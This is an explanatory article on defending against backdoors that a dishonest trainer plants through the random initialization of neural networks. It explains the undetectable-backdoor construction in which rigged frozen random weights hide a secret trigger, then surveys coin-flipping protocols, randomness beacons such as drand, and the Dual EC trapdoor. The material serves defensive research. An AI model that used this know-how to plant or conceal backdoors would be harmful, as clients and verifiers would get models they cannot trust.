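# Verifier-chosen random initialization as a defense against backdoors planted through randomness

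## Random weights, backdoors and who picks the seed

Verifier-chosen random initialization is a proposed defense against one way of sabotaging a machine-learning model. Training a neural network uses many random numbers, most visibly the starting values of its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior). In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that, for some simple types of network, whoever picks these random numbers can use them to hide a secret way of controlling the finished model. Nobody can find it by examining the weights afterwards, at least not with a realistic amount of computing. Under the defense, a verifier picks the random numbers instead of the party that trains the model.

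The trainer makes the model and may be dishonest. The verifier receives or audits the model and wants some assurance about how the trainer made it. The two could be a cloud company and its client, or an AI developer and a regulator.

### What goes into a training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, write a training run as a function of an ordered dataset D, a bundle M and a noise term c. The bundle holds whatever else one needs to repeat the run: the choice of model, the optimizer that adjusts the weights, the loss function that scores errors, the random seeds. The noise term stands for small hardware effects that nobody controls. For a dispute about randomness it helps to lift the random numbers out of the bundle and give them their own place:

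weights = Train(data, code, coins)

Here, "code" means the architecture and the algorithm. "Coins" is the cryptographers' term for all the random numbers an algorithm uses, since each random bit is like a coin toss. Together with the training data, the code and coins determine the weights, apart from hardware noise.

Training uses randomness at several points. Trainers usually draw the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), because networks that start without randomness tend to get stuck in poor configurations, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. In most networks, training then adjusts all of these weights, but some designs leave the first layer at its random values and train only the later layers. The finished model contains this frozen layer exactly as the trainer drew it, which makes it the natural place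 to hide a backdoor planted through the randomness.

Random coins also determine the order of the training examples. With dropout, a common precaution against memorizing the training data, they determine which neurons to switch off at each step. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) adds uses that come before training, such as altering examples to enlarge the dataset and splitting the data into training and test sets.

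Randomness in training matters even when everyone is honest, though average scores can hide its effects. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models five times per condition. The final loss varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and slightly less when only one of them did. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained pools of 100 classifiers, varying one source of randomness and holding the others fixed, and found that models of nearly equal accuracy still disagreed about individual inputs. Varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement.

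The choice of random seed matters more on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the seed left accuracy on familiar data unchanged, but accuracy on a new kind of data differed by more than 90% in the most extreme case. So even honestly chosen seeds can greatly change a model's behavior on untested inputs, and a good validation score is weak evidence of what the seed did.

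### What a seed fixes

Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short number, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. The same seed and generator always produce the same stream. Choi and colleagues feed a single seed s into two public generators, where G_r(s) gives the starting weights and G_p(s) gives the order of the data. This fixed, public step from seed to random choices is called the seed expansion. Anyone who has s can repeat it and compare the result with the starting weights that the trainer claims to have used.

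In ordinary practice, a seed controls less of the randomness in training than one might expect. The appendix to *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, describes a typical mistake. The seed controlled the starting weights and the dropout but was not passed to the component that shuffles the data, so three runs with different seeds all used the examples in the same order.

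Implementations of the same random number generator can also differ. Bertrand and colleagues compared generators across four widely used Python libraries and found that PyTorch's version of Philox could not reproduce the reference algorithm's output, even from an identical internal state. Two parties who agree on a seed therefore also have to agree on how it is expanded into random numbers, including which software library is used, and check that every random draw in the run comes from that expansion.

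Without an agreed seed, the verifier cannot check a model by repeating the training. Two runs of the same procedure from different starting weights produce different, equally valid models, so there is no correct answer to compare against. This problem is the starting point for *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training. Using the same random choices in each run leaves far fewer sources of variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator with identical starting weights, data order and training noise. The only remaining source of variation was the order in which several processors added rounded numbers.

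Choosing the starting weights can help an attacker cheat even without cryptography. Some attackers on earlier schemes for verifying training chose "random" starting weights that were close to the final weights they wanted. Choi and colleagues note that a verifier's tests for whether starting weights look random are loose enough for an attacker to evade.

### The bank and the loan classifier

The 2022 proof comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. To show what a trainer might want to hide, the paper gives the example of a bank that outsources a loan classifier to a service provider called Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or denies the loan. The bank tests the finished classifier on past cases it withheld from Snoogle and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

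However, Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved. It sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for. The bank's accuracy check cannot catch the scheme because its test cases almost certainly include no application with those exact changes.

The formal definition splits this into two algorithms. Backdoor is a training procedure. It takes the data and returns a classifier h together with a secret, the backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, subject to two conditions:

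- the distance between x and x′ is at most a set bound γ;
- h(x′) = −h(x), where the classifier's two possible answers are +1 and −1.

In the example, Snoogle runs Backdoor in place of honest training, and Activate is the profile-cleaning service. The conditions must hold for every x in a specified set of inputs, which in the strongest constructions is essentially all of them. Being hard to find is a separate property that nothing so far requires of the backdoor.

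Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are very slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Ordinary adversarial examples arise without anybody planting them, and anyone with enough access and patience can look for them, whereas using a backdoor takes a key. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a dishonest trainer can backdoor even a training method that guarantees models free of adversarial examples, and the resulting model will look like the robust one the client ordered.

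They also compare how much the input must change. For inputs made of d numbers, naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of about √d, while their backdoors need about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 100 for the adversarial examples and 10 for the backdoors.

The key may give its holder less of an advantage than this suggests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 work never examined how well an attacker could do without the key, and reports that for that work's main construction, such an attacker can do better than the key holder. Honest models of that type must then be about as fragile, since otherwise the fragility would reveal the backdoor. The definition still separates the two phenomena cleanly,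 but whether a given backdoor gives its owner a power that others lack has to be proved case by case. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove this for their own construction.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectable backdoors using an idea from cryptography. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models produced by the honest procedure, Train, from models produced by the dishonest one, Backdoor. When earlier researchers called a backdoor hard to detect, they usually meant that existing detectors missed it, and such claims stopped holding when someone built a better detector.

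Two sources of samples are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has negligible advantage in telling them apart. A test takes a sample and outputs 1 or 0, and its advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from the first source and the probability that it does so on a sample from the second. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "feasible", and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from a million fair coin tosses with more than negligible advantage.

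They are nothing of the sort, of course. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, a vanishing share of all strings of a million bits, and a test with unlimited time could try every seed. Total variation distance captures this difference, because it ignores computing cost. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, or, for densities p and q,

½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

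A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01, so no test of a single toss can have an advantage above 0.01. The pseudorandom string and the truly random one are almost at the maximum distance of 1, but no feasible test can tell them apart.

If a rigged model is within a small statistical distance ε of an honest one, no test can tell them apart with an advantage greater than ε, however much computing power it uses. The 2022 backdoors are only computationally indistinguishable from honest models, so their safety from detection depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

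Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how much of the model the tester can examine. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by only submitting inputs and reading the outputs. For example, a classifier can have an extra module that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the normal answer when it finds one. Nobody without the signing key can forge a signature, so nobody else will trigger the module by querying the model. But someone who inspects the model's internals may see the module.

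A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it, even given the complete model, including every weight. One example is a layer of weights that looks like Gaussian noise in every direction except a secret one, along which the values fall into stripes. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain that this guarantee is strictly stronger than undetectability to a tester who can only query the model, because a tester with the weights can run all the same queries and also inspect the internals. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definitions for larger models.

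Quanta Magazine matches the two kinds of backdoor to two reasons for outsourcing. A company without machine-learning expertise hands over its data and tries out whatever model comes back, so a black-box backdoor is enough to fool it. A company that knows which model it wants and lacks only the computers to train it will specify the architecture and the training procedure and inspect the returned weights closely, so fooling it takes a white-box backdoor. A rule about the random numbers makes sense for the second company, because it has already specified everything else.

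### Where inspection stops

The 2022 white-box result applies to networks with a single hidden layer. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes the inputs through a frozen random layer and trains only a linear classifier on top. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws the random layer from the striped distribution and follows the rest of the method as specified.

Collins and colleagues built such a backdoor using only two ordinary scientific Python libraries. They ran a handful of statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference from clean models, but other tests might still detect the backdoor. They did not try to reproduce the underlying hardness argument. The general claim that the backdoor is undetectable rests on the 2022 proof, which assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers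 believe.

The bank could dictate the data and the algorithm, and could even demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran exactly that algorithm on exactly that data. Snoogle could supply a valid proof and still deliver a backdoored classifier because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, it only has to tamper with the random number generator. Asking Snoogle to disclose its random numbers would not help either, because in a frozen layer those numbers are the weights, which the bank already has.

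No feasible test, then, can tell an honest random matrix from a rigged one by examining its entries. The difference lies in how somebody produced them. This shifts the question from the finished model to the start of the training run. If the verifier chooses the randomness, helps generate it, or gets proof that the trainer drew it honestly, does the backdoor disappear, and what can a dishonest trainer still do?

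## Coin flipping and public randomness since 1981

Two parties who distrust each other can produce a random number that neither chose. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Alice flips the coin and Bob calls it over the phone, he cannot check whether she reports the result truthfully. Blum's solution has three steps: commit, reply and reveal.

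### Commit, reply, reveal

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob first agree on a one-way function f, meaning one that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

1. Commit: Alice picks a secret whole number x and sends Bob f(x).
2. Reply: Bob guesses whether x is even or odd.
3. Reveal: Alice sends x. Bob computes f(x) himself and checks that it matches what she sent before. If he guessed right the coin is heads, otherwise tails.

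The value f(x) is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It has to be hiding, which means Bob cannot work out from f(x) whether x is even. Otherwise he would always guess right. It also has to be binding, which means Alice cannot later produce a different number that fits f(x). Otherwise she could wait for his guess and then reveal whichever answer suits her.

With an ordinary one-way function, it may be hard to recover the whole of x but still easy to tell whether x is even. Blum suspected that functions that hide every such property might not exist, so he built his protocol on squaring instead. Bob multiplies two large secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks x and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. Every such square has four square roots modulo n. A quickly computed label, the Jacobi symbol,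 is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two, and Bob has to guess the label of the root that Alice picked. Bob learns nothing about the label from the square, however much computing power he has, because both labels are equally likely.

Here is a run with toy numbers, n = 7 × 11 = 77, that produces four bits. A right guess gives 1 and a wrong guess gives 0.

| Coin | Alice's secret x | Alice sends x² mod 77 | Label of x | Bob's guess | Bit |
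|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 23 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 53 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 58 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Alice now knows that the string is 1011, but Bob does not. When she reveals her four numbers, he squares them, compares the results with what she sent, and computes the labels.

To make the first bit 0, Alice needs a square root of 23 with the label −1, such as 45. But 45 − 10 = 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so anyone who has both roots can factor n. Factoring 77 is easy, but Blum proposed primes of 80 digits and assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor their product within five years.

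Bob could also cheat by choosing an n for which all the roots of a square have the same label. Blum therefore has Alice test n first. Bob sends her 80 squares, she names a label at random for each, and he has to produce a root with that label. A bad n passes with probability 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Alice learns the bits before Bob does, so the protocol is useful for more than settling bets. Blum recommended it whenever Alice needs a secret random number and would benefit from picking a special one. Bob can force her to use a random number without learning it, and she can later prove to him that she did.

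Today's protocols usually commit with a hash function H, a public function that turns any input into a short, scrambled-looking string. To commit to a value s, Alice picks a long random string r and publishes H(s, r). If she published H(s) instead, Bob could hash every likely value of s until one matched.

### Combining several contributions

*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a version with a paper envelope in which both people contribute a bit. Bob writes his bit down and seals it, Alice announces hers, and then they open the envelope and combine the two. The usual way to combine bits is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. For longer strings, one applies it position by position. The method extends to any number of parties:

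1. Each party i picks a string sᵢ of k bits and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are public, everyone opens theirs.
3. The result is S = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ.

One honest party is enough to make S uniformly random. Suppose only party 1 is honest and picks s₁ uniformly, and let t be the XOR of everyone else's strings. For any target v, S equals v exactly when s₁ = v ⊕ t. Since s₁ is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ strings, this happens with probability 1/2ᵏ.

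The argument requires t to be independent of s₁, so all the commitments must be public before anyone opens one. Suppose instead that three parties announce their strings in turn, without commitments. The first announces 0110 and the second announces 1011, and the XOR of the two is 1101. If the third party wants the result 0000, it announces 1101. It can force any other result the same way, even if the first two parties chose their strings honestly at random.

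A subtler way to cheat is to copy. Bob can submit Alice's commitment as his own without knowing what is inside, then repeat her opening once she reveals it. The two strings are identical, so they cancel and the result is always zero. Parties can prevent this by putting their names inside their commitments, so that a copied commitment does not count.

### Walking away

A commitment stops Alice from changing her number but doesn't force her to reveal it. In Blum's protocol, she knows the result as soon as Bob has guessed, so if she dislikes it, she can hang up and claim that the call dropped. If Bob then tosses his own coin to settle the matter, Alice wins 75% of the time, because she wins half of all cases by finishing the protocol and half of the rest through Bob's coin.

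Blum knew that one party could stop early, and he relied on the law to deal with it. Both parties sign their messages, and if one stops, the other can ask a judge to make them finish. The case must come to court within five years of the publication of n, because Blum did not expect its factors to stay secret for longer.

Could a cleverer protocol do without the judge? Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that none can do so completely. Define the bias of a bit as the distance between its probability of being 0 and ½. Suppose the two parties exchange messages for r rounds and, if both are honest, end up with the same bit with probability ½ + ε. Then some attacker can give the honest party's bit a bias of at least

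ε / (4r + 1).

If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). For ten rounds that is about 1.2 percentage points. A protocol needs at least 125,000 rounds for its worst bias to fall below one in a million.

The proof uses fallback bits. At every moment, Alice's fallback bit is the one she would output if Bob sent nothing more, and Bob's is defined the same way. Before the first message, the two bits are independent, so they agree about half the time unless one is already biased, in which case the other party can exploit the bias by quitting at once. By the end, they have become the final outputs and agree with probability ½ + ε, so the probability of agreement must increase somewhere in between. At that point, one party's fallback bit carries information about the final result that the other's does not yet reflect.

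An attacker can use this lead by following the protocol honestly up to that point and computing his own fallback bit. If it is the bit he wants, he sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise he quits immediately. Cleve defines 4r + 1 such attackers, for the different rounds, parties and preferred bits, and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves that much. They only run the honest program and stop early, so stronger encryption does not help against them.

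Cleve also gives a protocol that limits the bias. Bob encrypts r random bits, each under its own key, and sends them to Alice at the start. In each round Alice announces a random bit, Bob gives her the key to one of his bits, and they XOR the two. The outcome is the majority of the r results. If Bob quits, Alice continues with random bits in place of his. Quitting lets him change at most one result, which affects the majority only when the count is almost tied, and this happens with probability of order 1/√r. That is still well above the lower bound of order 1/r, and cryptographers needed more than twenty years to find a two-party protocol that reaches it.

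The limit applies to long strings as well as single bits, because any yes-or-no property that a random string has about half the time is itself a coin toss.

### Honest majorities, deposits and defaults

With more than two parties, the achievable bias depends on how many are dishonest. Cleve notes that earlier protocols achieve a negligible bias under standard cryptographic assumptions if fewer than half are dishonest. Once half or more are, the 1/r limit applies again, because each half of the group can be treated as a single party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for over two decades the best protocols for this case had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of corrupt parties.

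An honest majority helps because the remaining parties can recover the contribution of one that quits. Each party splits its contribution into shares and gives one to every party, so that any k parties can rebuild the contribution and fewer than k learn nothing about it. If t of the n parties are dishonest, they must be too few to rebuild a contribution early (t < k), and the honest parties must be able to rebuild it without them (k ≤ n − t). Both conditions can hold only if 2t < n. Beaver, in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, shows that under the same condition, and with a broadcast channel, a group can compute any function of its members' private inputs and reveal only the result. Two parties have an honest majority only when both are honest, so a trainer and a verifier alone cannot use this method.

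With a deposit, each party locks up money beforehand and loses it if it fails to open its commitment. A party can still quit, so the deposit deters only those who expect to gain less than its value from a different result. Whoever sets the deposit has to estimate that gain in advance, which is hard if a party's reason for wanting a particular result is secret.

Using a default value for missing bits can let the last party to open choose the result. Suppose a missing bit counts as 0. Bob commits to 1 and waits for Alice to open her bit a. If he then opens his bit, the result is a ⊕ 1, and if he stays silent, it is a. He can therefore always get the result he wants, whereas a replacement coin would have given it to him 75% of the time. With long strings, Bob can choose between two results, and m colluding parties who open last can choose among up to 2ᵐ.

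For the car, a simple default rule works: whoever hangs up loses it. Cryptographers call this setting weak coin flipping, meaning that the two sides are known to want opposite results. Even weak coin flipping needs cryptography. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, if computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check, a cheater could bias any such protocol by nearly ¼ or more. The default rule doesn't work for a random string that many people will use for different purposes, because no value of the string counts as a loss for the person who quits.

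### One trusted operator

People can take random numbers from a public source instead of running a protocol each time. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) credits this idea to the computer scientist Michael Rabin and describes a beacon as a public service that publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. *SoK* (2022), a survey by Raikwar and Gligoroski, lists four requirements for beacons that many parties run together: nobody should be able to predict the output (unpredictability), influence it (bias resistance) or stop it (availability), and anyone should be able to check it (public verifiability). *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) explains that public verifiability means third parties who took no part must be able to verify each value from public information alone.

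The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a randomness beacon since 2013 and upgraded it in 2018 (Booth, 2020, *Integration of the NIST Randomness Beacon with External Modules*). It publishes a "pulse" of 512 random bits every 60 seconds. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse combines the output of at least two random number generators, and one of the generators in NIST's own beacon works by detecting photons. The beacon numbers, timestamps and signs every pulse and adds a hash of the previous one, which links the pulses into a chain. If NIST changed an old pulse, the hashes after it would no longer match.

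The chain protects past pulses from alteration, but it doesn't prove that a pulse was random when NIST published it. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* points out that the owner of such a beacon, or an intruder in its machine, can influence or predict future values. NIST could generate a thousand candidates and sign the one it liked best, and the chain would still be valid.

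NIST's design reduces this risk in two ways. A pulse can include an outside value that nobody could have known earlier, such as a public number from that day, which proves that NIST did not prepare the pulse long in advance. Each beacon also commits to some of its randomness ahead of time, as in the sealed-envelope method, so users can safely combine several beacons as long as at least one operator is honest.

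NIST planned to finish its reference document for beacons in 2022, but its project page, last updated in February 2025, still lists the document as a draft. NIST also labels its beacon service a beta version and warns users never to use the published values as secret keys, since everyone can read them.

### Splitting the operator: drand

drand, short for distributed randomness, replaces the single operator with a group. The group is called the League of Entropy, and Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade* names its founders in 2019: Protocol Labs, the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security and the University of Chile.

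The members share a secret signing key that none of them has ever seen whole. For example, the secret 6 can be stored as the value at x = 0 of the line q(x) = 6 + 3x, counting modulo 11. Three members receive the points q(1) = 9, q(2) = 1 and q(3) = 4. Any two points determine the line and therefore q(0) = 6. A single point fits one line for every possible secret, so it reveals nothing about the secret. A threshold of t members requires a polynomial of degree t − 1.

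drand's *Cryptography* describes the whole procedure. The first two steps happen once, and the others happen in every round:

1. Each member picks a random number and splits it into shares, one for every member. It also publishes commitments that let the others check their shares, and members who hand out bad shares have to correct them or drop out.
2. Each member i adds up the shares it received. The sum sᵢ is its share of the group secret s, which is the total of all the random numbers. The group also computes a public key that belongs to s.
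3. In each round, every member applies its share to a hash of the round number m and publishes the result, sᵢ·H(m), as a partial signature.
4. Anyone who has collected t valid partial signatures can combine them into the group signature σ = s·H(m). The arithmetic that would rebuild s from t shares rebuilds s·H(m) from t partial signatures, and s itself stays secret.
5. The random value for the round is the hash of σ, and anyone can check σ against the public key.

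Each combination of key and round number has only one valid signature, whichever t members contribute. A member who dislikes the coming value can refuse to sign, but the value still appears if t others sign. This solves the problem of the quitter much as an honest majority does. According to drand's documentation, a dishonest member can influence the group secret while the members are creating it, but this is harmless for signatures.

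*quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023) reports that drand's faster network produces a value every three seconds and that its threshold in October 2023 was 12 of 22 nodes. Twelve colluding nodes could compute the group secret and, with it, every future value. They could not change a value, however, because the key and the round number determine it. The network would stop if 11 nodes went offline, because the remaining 11 could not reach the threshold.

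Fewer than 12 organizations would have to collude. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status*, in a copy from June 2026, lists three nodes under Protocol Labs' name, and drand has announced that the company Randamu will maintain them. At the 2023 threshold of 12 nodes, ten organizations would therefore be enough, or fewer if others also run several nodes. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, the League consists of 15 independent organizations. In 2024, the League's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* still gave the number as more than twenty.

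Former members of the League may also be able to compute the group's secret. The League regularly holds "resharing" ceremonies, which issue new shares so that members can join or leave. The League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* is part of a plan to hold one ceremony in each quarter of 2026. But Romailler points out that anyone who controls enough shares at any one time can compute the secret. The older drand network, which produces a value every 30 seconds, restarted in July 2020 with nine nodes and a threshold of five, according to the League of Entropy's *Drand mainnet relaunch* (2020). If resharing has left the group's secret unchanged since then, any five of those nine operators who kept their old shares could still compute it.

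In practice drand has been reliable. Its status page showed 100% uptime over the preceding 90 days. The League of Entropy's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that the beacon kept running when a software bug spoiled a ceremony in December 2020. The cryptocurrency network Filecoin depends on drand's values to decide who may add the next block.

### Making the last contributor too slow

drand's documentation cites a 2025 talk by the cryptographer Joseph Bonneau for the view that nobody can improve on drand without verifiable delay functions. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch introduced these in *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018). Such a function takes a set amount of time to compute, even for someone with many processors. It has only one correct output for each input, and anyone can check that output quickly.

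The best-known construction returns to Blum's squaring. Start with a number x, square it modulo a large n, square the result, and continue T times, which gives

y = x^(2^T) mod n.

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand processors are no faster than one. Whoever computes y can add a short proof that lets others confirm it without repeating the work. Anyone who knows the factors of n can take a shortcut, so users must either be sure that nobody knows them or use a kind of arithmetic that has no such shortcut.

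To produce a random string, everyone publishes a contribution before a deadline. A hash of all the contributions goes into the delay function, whose output is the random string. Suppose contributions are open for ten minutes and the function takes two hours. The last contributor sees all the other contributions but cannot find out in time what result any particular choice would give, so they might as well choose at random. Nobody has to reveal anything afterwards, so nobody can spoil the result by walking away. This also avoids Cleve's limit, because his attacker has to compute a fallback bit before deciding whether to quit, and here that computation takes too long.

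One honest contributor is therefore enough, provided that nobody's hardware is much faster than everyone else expects. If an attacker can square 12 times as fast as the public, two hours of squaring takes the attacker ten minutes and the attack works again. Users can choose a longer delay to be safe, but then they wait longer for their random number.

Physicists are working on the same problem of trust with Bell tests, in which they measure pairs of entangled particles and find correlations too strong for the results to have been fixed in advance. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder use such a test for a newer beacon. According to IEEE Spectrum, NIST carries out the test, the university analyzes the data, and drand supplies an independent random number for the final step. Each keeps its own chain of records, linked to the other two. But NIST says a Bell test assures only the people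 who run the experiment that nobody manipulated the numbers. Certificates from quantum computers might one day convince outsiders as well. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) outlines a beacon of this kind that would not need an honest operator, but leaves its rigorous analysis to future research.

### Choosing between them

| Source | Whom to trust | Who can bias it | Who can predict it | What outsiders can check later |
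|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit and reveal | One honest party, and nobody quitting | Whoever opens last, by quitting | Whoever opens last, shortly before the end | The signed messages, if the parties publish them |
| Shared secrets with an honest majority | More than half of the members | A dishonest half | A dishonest half | Depends on the protocol |
| NIST beacon | NIST | NIST or an intruder | NIST or an intruder | Signature, time and chain, but not how NIST drew the number |
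| drand (2023 figures) | At least 11 of 22 nodes | Nobody, once the key exists | 12 colluding nodes | That the value is the only valid one for its round |
| Delay function | One honest contributor | Someone with much faster hardware | Someone with much faster hardware | All contributions and the proof |

If Alice and Bob collude in a commit-and-reveal protocol, they can choose any result and write a flawless set of messages to match. A verifier who took part honestly has good evidence that the number is random, but a member of the public who reads the messages later has to trust that at least one of the two was honest. A delay function lets skeptics avoid this problem by adding their own contribution.

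Predicting a beacon's values can help a cheat as much as biasing them. Twelve colluding drand nodes cannot change the value of a round, but if they can also choose which round counts, they can look through future values and pick one that suits them. People who use a beacon therefore have to settle everything else first, including which round counts. On *Random winners anyone can check*, a website for prize draws, the organizer publishes the rules before anyone enters. The site then locks the list of entries, publishes a hash of it, and draws the winners with the first drand value that appears at least five minutes later. If the organizer could still edit the list after seeing that value, they could rig the draw however good the beacon was.

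## Rigged constants in cryptography, 2005 to 2016

Many cryptographic algorithms contain constants, fixed numbers that the designer publishes and every user shares. They often look random, and users cannot tell from the numbers how the designer chose them. A dishonest designer can therefore hide a trapdoor in them, a secret that makes a hard problem easy for whoever holds it. A client who receives a network with a frozen random layer is in much the same position, and cryptographers spent a decade working out what users can demand of the designer.

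### Dual EC and its two points

The best-known case is Dual EC DRBG, a pseudorandom generator that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2005 and NIST in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, here the set of solutions (x, y) to y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A simple rule adds two points on the curve to give a third, and sP is the sum of s copies of a point P. Computing sP is fast, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover s from P and sP.

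Dual EC has two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret internal state s. At each step it outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without its top 16 bits, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP. An outsider who sees the output cannot work back to s. However, the number of points on the curve is prime, so P must be some multiple of Q, say P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can predict the generator:

1. From one output, reconstruct the point R = sQ. This means trying all 2¹⁶ values of the missing bits and solving the curve's equation for y.
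2. Compute dR. Since R = sQ, this equals s·dQ = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state. All later outputs follow from it.

For example, suppose the generator uses the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6), and drops no bits. In state 2, it outputs 6, the x-coordinate of 2Q, and moves to state 16, the x-coordinate of 2P. The attacker sees the 6, finds the point (6, 3) on the curve and triples it to get (16, 13). Its x-coordinate is the new state, 16, so the attacker can compute the next output, 10, which is the x-coordinate of 16Q.

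Shumow and Ferguson described this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a set of conference slides from August 2007, and tested it on a real curve with a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they did not know how the standard's Q was chosen, and so could not tell whether its designer knew d, but they did not accuse NIST of planting a back door.

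Examining Q more closely would not have revealed a backdoor. Some d exists for every pair of points, so its existence is not evidence of one. A designer who picks a random multiplier and computes Q from P gets a uniformly random point, as does a designer who draws Q honestly. Because the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, no test, even with unlimited computing power, can determine from Q whether somebody kept the multiplier.

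### What came out from 2013 on

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the algorithm's history from emails, drafts and patent files. In October 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which means somebody once knew the link between the two points. He wrote that one could also generate Q in a standard, open way, but that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had vetoed this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

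NIST kept Dual EC in its standard after the 2007 talk, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it. Products that used their own points could not be certified under the US government's standard for cryptographic products.

In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had written the standard and engineered the weakness. Three months later, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software. By then, RSA had warned developers not to use that default, as Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted.

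Bernstein and colleagues also helped test how well the attack works on encrypted web connections, which send some random numbers openly and use others to make secret keys. Since the d for the official points is not public, the researchers replaced the points in four software libraries with ones whose d they knew. They also had to fix a bug in one library that stopped Dual EC from working at all. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the generator's state took between a few seconds and about three hours, or longer if a library had mixed in extra data that the attacker had to guess.

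### Deriving constants from a hash

In January 2005, before the standard existed, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described both the back door and a way to avoid it. The designer hashes a string, uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q, and publishes the string so that others can repeat the calculation. This prevents the designer from choosing d and computing Q from it. Trying a billion strings does not help either, because each one gives a new discrete logarithm problem that is just as hard.

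Hashing gives much weaker protection if weak constants are common enough for the designer to find one by trial and error. For example, the curve itself is also a constant, and some curves might have a weakness that only the designer knows about. NIST's curves come from hashes of seeds that the NSA supplied in the late 1990s. Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* reports a rumor that the seeds are hashes of English sentences. The man who picked the seeds died in 2023, and there is a $12,000 prize for recovering the original sentences.

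Several standards describe such curves as "verifiably random", and one claims that hashing rules out trapdoors. The website BADA55 Crypto objects that users who check a curve verify only that someone computed a hash correctly. They do not learn how many other seeds the designer tried and threw away.

### Counting the choices

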